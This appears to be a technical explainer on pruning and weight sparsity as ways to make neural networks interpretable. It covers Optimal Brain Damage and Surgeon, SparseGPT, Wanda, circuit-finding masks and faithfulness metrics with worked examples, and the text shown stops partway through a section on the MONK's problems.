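# Pruning and sparse weights as ways to make neural networks interpretable

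## What pruning is and what counts as an interpretable network

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network, usually by setting some of its weights to zero. Most engineers prune to save memory, computing time and energy. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have also hoped that pruning would leave a network small enough for a person to read and check. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes this hope in work that Mozer and Smolensky published in 1988, when networks had tens to hundreds of weights. The survey leaves open whether the hope is realistic for networks with millions or billions of weights.

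A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, also called neurons, stand in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer this is

$$x_1 = \max(0,\; W_1 x_0 + b_1),$$

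where $x_0$ holds the inputs, the matrix $W_1$ holds the weights and $b_1$ holds a constant for each unit.

Training sets the weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output $f(x; w)$ lies from the desired output $y$, and the training loss is the average over $N$ examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_n, f(x_n; w)\big).$$

The training program calculates how the loss $L$ would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower $L$, and repeats this many times. Nobody picks the individual values, so the finished network comes with no explanation of what they do.

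### What gets removed, and when

A layer of 1,000 units that takes input from another 1,000 has a million weights. An engineer who deletes half of the units gets a smaller network that is still dense, which means almost all its weights are nonzero. If she instead deletes half of the individual weights, all 1,000 units remain, each with about 500 inputs. The difference matters for interpretability because units are usually what people try to name when they interpret a network.

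Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Second-order methods such as Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) use the curvature of the loss to estimate how much removing each weight would increase the loss.

One-shot pruning removes all the weights to be pruned in a single step, while gradual pruning alternates removal with more training. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of an image classifier's remaining weights and retrained it. After eight rounds, this leaves $0.8^8$, or 16.8%, of the original weights.

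The retraining is called recovery finetuning, and it can be done in quite different ways. The standard recipe keeps the surviving weights and trains them a little further in small steps. Frankle and Bau instead reset the surviving weights to the values they had early in the original training and repeated most of that training, which gives the network far more freedom to develop new internal representations. Even mild finetuning changes an unpruned network, so it is hard to tell what pruning did without a dense copy that received the same finetuning. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, compared pruned image classifiers with such a copy.

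Researchers can also skip the dense stage and train a network with most of its weights constrained to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, applies this method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the paper's sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

That figure describes weight sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, which is the same for every input. Activation sparsity is the share of units that are inactive on a given input, and the set of inactive units changes with the input. A network can have high weight sparsity and low activation sparsity, or the reverse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer may fire at a time, with no limit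 on the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues limited both weights and activations, but their limit on activations was looser, at 1 in 4.

### Why researchers expected sparsity to help

One argument for sparse networks is that each neuron has fewer connections to trace. In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and anyone who wants to know what it responds to has to follow all of those connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to make networks easier to understand by using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

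The other part concerns superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. Researchers proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. They thought some of their findings would probably carry over to real networks, but were much less certain about others, including the geometry.

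Three concepts and two units are enough to show how it works. Let each concept be a direction in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only the first concept is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. A later unit that checks for the first concept gets 1, and units that check for the other two get $-\tfrac12$, which the rule about negative numbers turns into zero, so the later units identify the concept correctly. With two concepts present, each reads as only $\tfrac12$. With all three, the directions cancel and both units show zero. Superposition is therefore useful when few concepts occur together and the network can tolerate some interference. A person who looks at one of the two units sees a mixture of concepts.

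Writing the three concepts into two shared units takes five nonzero weights, while giving each concept its own unit takes three. A tight limit on nonzero weights therefore favours one concept per unit, as long as there are enough units. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument, and they supply the extra units by widening their models while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. The argument also fits a picture in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), in which a dense network is a compressed version of a larger, sparser one with a single concept per neuron.

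Pruning a finished network removes weights but adds no units, so the argument from superposition supports wide networks trained sparse much better than it supports pruned ones. Even spare units may not be enough to keep concepts separate. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues that several concepts can land on one neuron because of the random starting weights, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own, and that training then reinforces the overlap.

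Pruning could also make a network harder to interpret. Frankle and Bau offer this as one of three hypotheses. A large network has room to represent many recognisable concepts separately, and as it loses parameters it has to learn compressed representations that obscure them. Korznikov and colleagues later produced this kind of compression deliberately by training a dense layer to imitate the sparse layer of their language model. They found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. The concern seems strongest when pruning removes whole units, because pruning single weights leaves the number of units unchanged, though each unit has fewer connections.

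### Five meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a pruned network more interpretable have meant at least five different things by it.

Some researchers call a network interpretable if a person can write down the rule it follows. For example, a network with two on-off inputs might compute "on if exactly one input is on". If only a few weights survive pruning, a reader can confirm this rule for all four possible input combinations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on such functions and searched for explanations of this sort, written as sequences of logic gates.

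In work on image classifiers the word has more often meant that single units match human concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, put a number on this. Their method takes images in which people have labelled every pixel with colours, textures, objects and scenes, marks the region where a unit is unusually active, and compares it with the region of each concept:

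$$\frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}.$$

Frankle and Bau, who used the method on pruned networks, counted a unit as interpretable when the ratio exceeded 0.05. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size exceed it when they share about a tenth of their area. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a similar standard to single weights.

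A third meaning concerns only how the units are connected, regardless of what the modules do. It treats the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as lines, and asks whether the units form modules, groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Following earlier work by Filan and colleagues, Zhang uses a clustering program to split the units into groups, then adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group. Zhang compares this sum with the same sum for copies of the network with shuffled weights, because any sparse graph is easier to divide into such groups than a dense one.

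"Interpretable" can also mean that the circuit for a task is small. A circuit is a set of units and connections that is said to carry out one task. Its nodes are single units or channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them. Gao and colleagues use the average number of edges per task as their main measure of interpretability, but they call circuit size only a proxy. A person still has to look at the nodes and say what each one does.

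The last meaning comes from learned models of physical systems, from which researchers hope to read off an equation. Suppose a network predicts the acceleration $a$ of a mass on a spring from its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and pruning leaves only $a = -\alpha x - \beta v$. A physicist can recognise stiffness and friction in the two terms and compare $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with measured values, which is a more direct check against the world than any of the other four meanings offers.

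A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. When Zhang pruned 70% of the weights of a vision transformer, a transformer-based image classifier, its score for modular wiring doubled, but the circuits behind its decisions grew slightly.

### Finding a circuit with a mask

To find a circuit, researchers switch nodes off and see what the network can do without. The usual way to switch a node off is mean ablation, which replaces its activation with its average over many inputs. The node then carries no information about the input at hand. A mask is the list of switches, with $m_i = 1$ if node $i$ stays on and $m_i = 0$ if it is ablated. The search looks for the mask that minimises

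$$\text{task loss}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a node.

One example is a network with four nodes that has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network adds its four activations and outputs a double quote if the sum is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

- Node A gives 4 after a double quote and 0 after a single one (mean 2).
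- Node B gives 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single one (mean 0).
- Node C follows the length of the line and gives 0.5 or −0.5, whatever the quote (mean 0).
- Node D always gives −2.

The results below for the main candidates use a standard loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is how far the sum falls on the correct side of zero, and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Nodes kept | Distance $s$ | Task loss | Task loss plus price |
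|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2.5 or 3.5 | 0.054 | 0.454 |
| A, B | 3 | 0.049 | 0.249 |
| A | 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| B | 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| none | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best circuit is node A alone. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it is A and B together, so the circuit's size depends on a setting that the researcher picks. Ablating node D changes nothing, because D is replaced with its average, which is the value it always has. The circuit still needs that −2, because without it the sum after a single quote would be 0 instead of negative. If the researcher had replaced ablated activations with zero instead, the best circuit at $\lambda = 0.1$ would have been A and D.

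A network with four nodes has only 16 possible masks, so a program can try them all. Zhang's image classifier has 74,160 nodes, which allow too many masks to try. The search instead gives each node an adjustable number, trains these numbers in the same way as weights, and keeps the nodes whose numbers are above zero. A hard on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so Gao and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve when they compute the direction of the next step.

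### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often a circuit or pruned model gives the same output as the original model. This percentage can overstate how well a circuit matches the model. If a classifier answers "alligator" for one image in a hundred, a circuit that never gives that answer agrees with it 99% of the time. Zhang therefore uses Cohen's kappa, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, which is zero for this circuit. Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

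A circuit is faithful if it reaches its output by the same computation as the original model, but the literature uses the word loosely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), like many papers, defines "faithfulness" as the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. This compares only outputs, so it is a kind of fidelity. The same paper also requires a circuit to be complete, meaning that ablating the circuit itself should destroy the performance. In the four-node network, A alone picks the right quote every time, but so does B when A is ablated. The search found a sufficient circuit but missed the backup. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that a circuit can be incomplete in this way even when it matches the whole model.

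Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication of part of Gao and colleagues' work, gives an example of fidelity without faithfulness. The model completes sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", where the right answer, "him", matches the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. On those prompts, a circuit can take a shortcut by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits found had low loss on these prompts but failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on the same-gender prompts, so it cannot have been relying on the shortcut. These circuits therefore reproduced the model's answers on the search prompts through a different computation.

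More testing of the same sort does not always settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues found several different circuits in one tiny network that all reproduced its behaviour without error. The score also depends on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower scores for a known circuit when the ablated parts receive activations from other prompts instead of averages. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a group of neurons for which replacing activations with zero and replacing them with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions.

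## How second-order pruning chooses and adjusts weights

To help an engineer choose which weights to delete, second-order pruning estimates how much the loss would rise without each one. It makes all of these estimates at once from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The engineer could instead measure each rise directly by setting each weight to zero in turn, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs over the data, and she would have to start again after every deletion.

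### The loss near a minimum

If the weights change from $w$ to $w + \delta w$, the Taylor expansion of the loss gives the change as

$$\delta L = g^\top \delta w + \tfrac12\, \delta w^\top H\, \delta w + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss along each weight. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes when weight $j$ moves. Training usually stops near a minimum, where the slopes are close to zero, so the gradient term drops out. Second-order methods also ignore the higher-order terms, which are small as long as the weights move only a little. This leaves

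$$\delta L \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j .$$

The diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ determine how much the loss rises when each weight changes alone, and the off-diagonal entries $H_{ij}$ describe how pairs of weights interact. If $H_{ij}$ is positive, lowering weight $i$ while raising weight $j$ increases the loss by less than the sum of the increases from making each change alone.

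### Optimal Brain Damage

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (around 1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied this formula to a network that read handwritten digits. The network had 2,578 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, which were very difficult to compute. They used only the diagonal entries, which take roughly as much computation as one gradient.

Deleting weight $q$ means a change of $\delta w_q = -w_q$. If nothing else moves, the estimated rise in loss, or saliency, is

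$$S_q = \tfrac12 H_{qq}\, w_q^2 .$$

Magnitude pruning is the special case in which all the $H_{qq}$ are equal. When they differ, a small weight in a direction where the loss curves steeply can matter more than a large weight in a flat direction. The procedure is to train the network, compute each weight's saliency, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrain and repeat.

Le Cun and his co-authors also tested the estimate by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters and comparing the total with the actual rise in the loss before retraining. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, and then diverged. The researchers attributed this to interactions between weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms, which grow once larger weights have to be deleted. With retraining, they could delete about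 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation. To their surprise, every Hessian they had computed had many off-diagonal entries about as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted one.

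For a given weight $q$, the task is to find the cheapest change of all the weights that brings $w_q$ to zero. If $e_q$ is the vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, this means

$$\min_{\delta w}\ \tfrac12\, \delta w^\top H\, \delta w \quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^\top \delta w + w_q = 0 .$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ brings the constraint into the function to be minimised:

$$\tfrac12\, \delta w^\top H\, \delta w + \lambda\,(e_q^\top \delta w + w_q).$$

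At the minimum the derivative with respect to $\delta w$ is zero, so $H\,\delta w = -\lambda e_q$ and therefore $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1} e_q$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = w_q / [H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The best change of the weights and its cost are then

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q, \qquad S_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

The program computes $S_q$ for every weight, deletes the weight with the lowest value, adjusts all the others by $\delta w$, and repeats the process with a new Hessian. The formulas don't specify when to stop, so the researcher has to decide. If $H$ is diagonal, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $H_{qq}$, the other weights do not change, and the method reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is at most $H_{qq}$, so adjusting the other weights can lower the estimated increase in error but never raise it.

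### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.8$, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.76}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.8 \\ -1.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -2.37 \\ -2.37 & 1.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Magnitude pruning removes $w_2$ because it is smaller, which raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Optimal Brain Damage removes $w_1$ instead, because that raises the loss by only $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 1^2 = 0.5$. Optimal Brain Surgeon calculates the increase after adjusting the remaining weight, which is $1/(2 \cdot 5.26) = 0.095$ for removing $w_1$ and $0.64/(2 \cdot 1.32) = 0.243$ for removing $w_2$. It therefore also removes $w_1$, and it adds $2.37/5.26 = 0.45$ to $w_2$.

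| Method | Removes | Weight that remains | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | $w_2$ | $w_1 = 1$ | 1.28 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $w_1$ | $w_2 = 0.8$ | 0.5 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_1$ | $w_2 = 1.25$ | 0.095 |

A single unit that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ has exactly this Hessian if its loss is half the mean squared error and the average of $x_i x_j$ equals $H_{ij}$ for every $i$ and $j$. The input $x_2$ is then typically twice as large as $x_1$, and if both average zero, their correlation is 0.9.

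Because the two inputs usually rise and fall together, $0.45\,x_2$ is a good guess at $x_1$, and Optimal Brain Surgeon adds this guess to the existing $0.8\,x_2$. Before pruning, $w_2$ gave the effect of $x_2$ with $x_1$ held fixed. Afterwards, about a third of $w_2$ (0.45 out of 1.25) stands in for $x_1$. An explanation of $w_2$ that was correct for the original network may therefore no longer hold, even though the weight is in the same place and the loss has hardly changed.

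The example also shows why magnitude is a poor guide. If someone records $x_2$ in units twice as large, its numbers halve and $w_2$ doubles to 1.6, so magnitude pruning now removes $w_1$ instead, even though the saliencies do not change. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for linear models with enough data to determine the weights. It also shows that when a model has more weights than training examples, the saliencies do depend on the units, because rescaling the inputs changes which of the many possible solutions training reaches.

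### Estimating the Hessian and its inverse

For a deeper network, Hassibi and Stork approximate $H$ from first derivatives. Let $X_k$ be the gradient of the network's output on training example $k$, a list of how much the output would change with each weight. For a network with one output, trained on $P$ examples with squared error,

$$H \approx \frac1P \sum_{k=1}^{P} X_k X_k^\top .$$

Each entry of the outer product $X_k X_k^\top$ is the product of two gradient entries. For the two-weight unit, the gradient is the input $(x_1, x_2)$, so its Hessian contained averages of $x_i x_j$. The exact Hessian also has a term that multiplies the curvature of the output by the remaining error on each example. Hassibi and Stork drop this term because a well-trained network makes only small errors.

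Hassibi and Stork leave the error-dependent term out of the Hessian even late in pruning, when the errors are no longer small. One of their reasons is that pruning should keep the network close to its current outputs, and the approximation in effect treats those outputs as the targets. This suits someone who wants to understand an existing network, including its mistakes. A follow-up paper by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues offers further support for the approximation and an explanation of why retraining a heavily pruned network can make it worse.

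Because the approximate Hessian is a sum of simple pieces, a program can build its inverse one example at a time. It starts from $H_0 = \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a small constant between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, and applies

$$H_{k+1}^{-1} = H_k^{-1} - \frac{H_k^{-1} X_{k+1} X_{k+1}^\top H_k^{-1}}{P + X_{k+1}^\top H_k^{-1} X_{k+1}} .$$

The denominator is a single number, so no step requires a matrix inversion. After one pass through the data, the result is the inverse of $H + \alpha I$. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the inverse well defined and slightly penalises large changes to the weights.

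### From whole networks to single layers

The recursion still requires storing a number for every pair of weights. Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, point out that for VGG-16, an image classifier with 133 million weights, the matrix would have 133 million rows and as many columns. They instead aimed for each pruned layer to produce nearly the same weighted sums as the original layer when given the same inputs.

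With this target the approximations of the Taylor expansion disappear. The squared difference between the two layers is exactly quadratic in the weights, and it starts at zero, which is its minimum. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, write the target as

$$\lVert W X - \widehat W X \rVert^2 ,$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $\widehat W$ the pruned ones, and each column of $X$ one sample of the layer's inputs. Every output unit has its own row of $W$, and the error is a sum over rows, so weights in different rows do not interact. The Hessian for each row is $H = 2XX^\top$, which is the matrix from the two-weight example up to a constant factor. It depends only on the layer's inputs. The desired outputs of the network do not enter it, and neither does anything that later layers do with the result.

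After a deletion, the Hessian of the remaining weights is the old one without row and column $p$. Frantar and his co-authors obtain its inverse from the old inverse with one step of elimination:

$$(H_{-p})^{-1} = \Big( H^{-1} - \tfrac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\, H^{-1}_{:,p}\, H^{-1}_{p,:} \Big)_{-p} .$$

The subscript $-p$ means "without row and column $p$". This formula makes it practical to remove weights one at a time and readjust the rest after each removal. Pruning all layers of ResNet50, a medium-sized image classifier, took just over an hour on one graphics processor.

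Language models are too large even for this method. Different rows lose different weights, so each row soon needs its own inverse. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this problem by going through the columns of $W$ from left to right. At each column, the program sets some weights to zero and adjusts only the weights to their right. The adjustable weights are then in the same columns in every row, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. The program chooses which weights to delete one block of 128 columns at a time, so that each choice takes earlier adjustments into account. The inputs come from 128 passages of web text. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

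Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, is simpler still. The score in SparseGPT for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant like $\alpha$. Set $\lambda$ to zero and treat $XX^\top$ as diagonal. Its $j$-th diagonal entry is $\lVert X_j \rVert^2$, the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all samples. The inverse of a diagonal matrix just inverts each entry, so

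$$S_{ij} = W_{ij}^2\, \lVert X_j \rVert^2 = \big( |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert \big)^2 .$$

Wanda ranks the weights of each output unit by $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$, weight size times input size, and deletes those with the lowest scores. In the two-weight example, the typical input sizes are 1 and 2, which gives scores of 1 and 1.6. Squaring and halving these scores gives 0.5 and 1.28, the saliencies from Optimal Brain Damage. Sun and his co-authors call Wanda a renaissance of that method, applied to each unit's output instead of the training loss.

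Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, which makes it attractive to someone who wants to read them, but the layer's output changes more than it does with SparseGPT. Su and Wang later measured the relative error in one attention layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B with 60% of the weights removed. It was 0.150 for magnitude pruning, 0.094 for Wanda and 0.061 for SparseGPT.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

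The same measurements come from *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026), a study of the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights. When SparseGPT removes a weight near the end of the order, few neighbouring weights are left to compensate. In some layers the largest weights are concentrated in a few blocks of columns, and the error rose sharply when SparseGPT reached such a block late. Frantar and Alistarh had kept the columns in their original order. *ROSE* moves the blocks that cause large errors to earlier in the order, which lowered the error in the attention layer from 0.061 to 0.051. The order also affects the values of the surviving weights, so it matters when interpreting the result.

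*OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) uses another method to choose which weights to delete, then solves for the best values of all the remaining weights at once. The adjustment therefore doesn't depend on the order in which weights are processed. This takes about 40 hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

Other work changes what pruning is meant to preserve. *MOONSHOT* (2026), a paper on pruning for several objectives at once, contrasts methods that approximate the training loss with methods that preserve each layer's output, and places Optimal Brain Compression in the second, layer-wise group. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) adapts the layer-wise approach to networks whose units feed back into one another, aiming to preserve their activity. *OBS-Diff* (2025) applies the layer-wise approach to diffusion models,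 which generate images.

The layer-wise Hessian leaves out interactions between layers. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, bring them back by computing, for each weight $i$, the sum

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j}\, \delta w_i\, \delta w_j$$

over weights in connected layers, without storing the full Hessian. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) deals with networks that have not quite reached a minimum. Its update includes a Newton step, which uses the slope and the curvature to move towards the minimum, and it judges the weights by their values after that step.

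*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the same compensation to the singular values of a weight matrix. Each singular value scales a pattern across the whole matrix, so removing one usually leaves every individual weight nonzero. The matrix becomes simpler to store, but a reader still has just as many connections to trace.

### What the theory guarantees

If the loss is quadratic and only one weight is removed, Optimal Brain Surgeon finds the weight whose removal increases the loss least and the best adjustment of the others. For the training loss of a real network, this is an approximation that holds near the trained weights. The layer-wise version is exact, but only for the layer's own error on the sampled inputs. In both cases, repeatedly removing the best single weight may not produce the best set of deletions, and finding that set is intractable for large layers.

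Dong and his co-authors connect the layer errors to the output of the whole network. If $\delta E^k$ is the squared error that pruning causes in layer $k$, and $\lVert \widehat W_l \rVert$ measures the overall size of the weights in layer $l$ after pruning, then the error of the final output on the training data is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big( \prod_{l=k+1}^{K} \lVert \widehat W_l \rVert \Big) \sqrt{\delta E^k} + \sqrt{\delta E^K}$$

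in a network with $K$ layers. Small layer errors therefore keep the final error small, unless the product of the weight sizes is large. They argue that the same product also scales the output itself, which would keep the relative error under control, but that part of the argument rests on an estimate and is not in the theorem.

In *The Iterative Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Wu, Modoranu and colleagues (2024) proved a convergence rate for an iterative version of these methods, which they wrote had no previously known guarantees. Their proof assumes that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Hassibi and Stork had reported that the Hessian of a trained network is normally degenerate, meaning that the loss does not curve in some directions. The proof therefore applies better to an idealised problem than to a large network.

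Even a perfect solution to the layer-wise problem may not give a better model, as Mozaffari and his co-authors state. For example, they accept their update only where it lowers a layer's error, but it still slightly reduced the average task accuracy of an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model pruned with a method called Thanos.

None of these guarantees extends to data with different statistics. In the two-weight example, suppose the pruned unit meets inputs of the same size as before but with no correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Half the mean squared difference between its output and the original output is now

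$$\tfrac12\,(1 \cdot 1^2 + 4 \cdot 0.45^2) = 0.905 ,$$

compared with 0.095 on the training data. Deleting $w_1$ without any compensation would have cost only 0.5 on the new inputs. The adjustment that helped on the training data does harm here, because $x_2$ no longer predicts $x_1$. The ranking of weights can change as well. *Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on pruning language models made up of many specialised subnetworks, notes that curvature scores and scores from first derivatives agree at a minimum on the training distribution but disagree when the data come from another domain.

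### Whether removing redundancy exposes structure

Pruning might make large networks easier to understand because they have more weights than their tasks need. If pruning deletes only the unnecessary weights, those that remain should reflect the task. Le Cun and his co-authors wrote that a simple network generalises well because it has probably "extracted the essence of the data and removed the redundancy from it". Hassibi and Stork went further and suggested that pruning might address the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible, because their pruned network for a small logical benchmark was simple enough for existing methods to recover the rules behind the data.

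Pruning has also helped designers learn which parts of their networks are unnecessary. Le Cun and his co-authors plotted the saliencies of an earlier digit-reading network with 10,000 parameters and found large groups of parameters it did not need. They removed an entire layer, and the classification error on test data fell slightly. The plots did not show what the remaining parts computed.

The two-weight example shows where the argument goes wrong. The original unit computes $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes $w_1$ because $x_2$ can replace most of what $x_1$ contributes. Someone who reads the pruned unit, $1.25\,x_2$, concludes that the output depends only on $x_2$. This is true of the pruned unit but not of the original, and if the data came from the rule $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$, the conclusion is also wrong about the data.

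Magnitude pruning would lead to the opposite conclusion about which input matters. If it removes $w_2$ and retraining then adjusts $w_1$, the unit computes $2.44\,x_1$. Its mean squared error is about 8% of the original output's mean square, compared with 3% for $1.25\,x_2$. Both versions are fairly accurate on the training data, but they use different inputs. Hassibi and Stork describe the same reversal in their own two-weight example and treat it as a mistake by magnitude pruning. For interpretation, the problem is that we can't tell from a low loss which version resembles the original unit.

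The problem gets worse when the redundancy is complete. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $2x_1$. Then $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$, $2.6\,x_1$ and $1.3\,x_2$ all give the same output, and no amount of such data would let us distinguish them. The inverse Hessian exists only because of the small constant $\alpha$. The saliencies come out at about $0.63\alpha$ for $w_1$ and $1.6\alpha$ for $w_2$, so the program deletes $w_1$ and leaves $1.3\,x_2$. That choice comes from $\alpha$, which is a numerical safeguard, and from the point where training happened to stop.

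Pruning can remove clutter without changing what a reader might have understood about the network when the deleted weights hardly interact with the others. If $H$ is diagonal, deleting a weight with near-zero saliency has this effect because the remaining weights are not adjusted. Layer-wise methods preserve some of this understanding even when weights do interact. They keep each unit's output nearly the same on the sampled inputs, so a unit that responded to a certain concept should mostly continue to do so. However, a reader who examines its incoming weights after pruning may reach a different explanation of how it detects the concept.

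It is hard to say how often surviving weights change their role in large models. Su and Wang found that more than 80% of weights in their SparseGPT experiments moved by less than 30%, whereas $w_2$ in the example moved by 56%. But Frantar and Alistarh cite evidence that the updates change weights significantly because of correlations, and they designed SparseGPT to account for this when choosing which weights to delete. Both findings can be true because a unit in a language model adds up thousands of inputs, so many small shifts can together replace a large deleted weight. A reader who checks the surviving weights one by one would barely notice these shifts.

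## Tests on small networks whose rules are known

In the two-weight example, we could see what pruning hid because we knew the original rule, $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$. Around 1990, several researchers ran tests of this kind by training a network on data generated by a short logical rule, pruning the network, and checking how much of the rule was left.

### Exclusive or

The smallest test uses exclusive or (XOR), the function that is on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with two inputs, one output unit and two hidden units between them. Each hidden unit and the output unit has two input weights and a constant, for a total of nine weights. The trained network had zero error on the four possible inputs.

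Hassibi and Stork then removed one weight by each of three methods, and each method picked a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon removed its weight and adjusted the other eight, the error was still zero. After magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage, even retraining could not restore XOR. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes picked a weight the network could spare, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. They don't say how many starting points they tried.

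A deletion is correct here if the network can still compute XOR. This is a good test of the saliency formula but a weak one of interpretability, because anyone can describe a network with four possible inputs by listing its four outputs.

### The MONK's problems

The MONK's problems are harder. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) used them to compare learning algorithms. Each of the three problems is to sort 432 possible robots into two classes by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a robot belongs to one class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, and to the other otherwise.

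Heads and bodies can be round, square or octagonal. The network gets one on-off input for each possible value of each feature, 17 in all. Let $h_r$ and $h_o$ be 1 if the head is round or octagonal, let $b_r$ and $b_o$ be the same for the body, and let $j$ be 1 if the jacket is red. The sum

$$D = (h_r - h_o) - (b_r - b_o)$$

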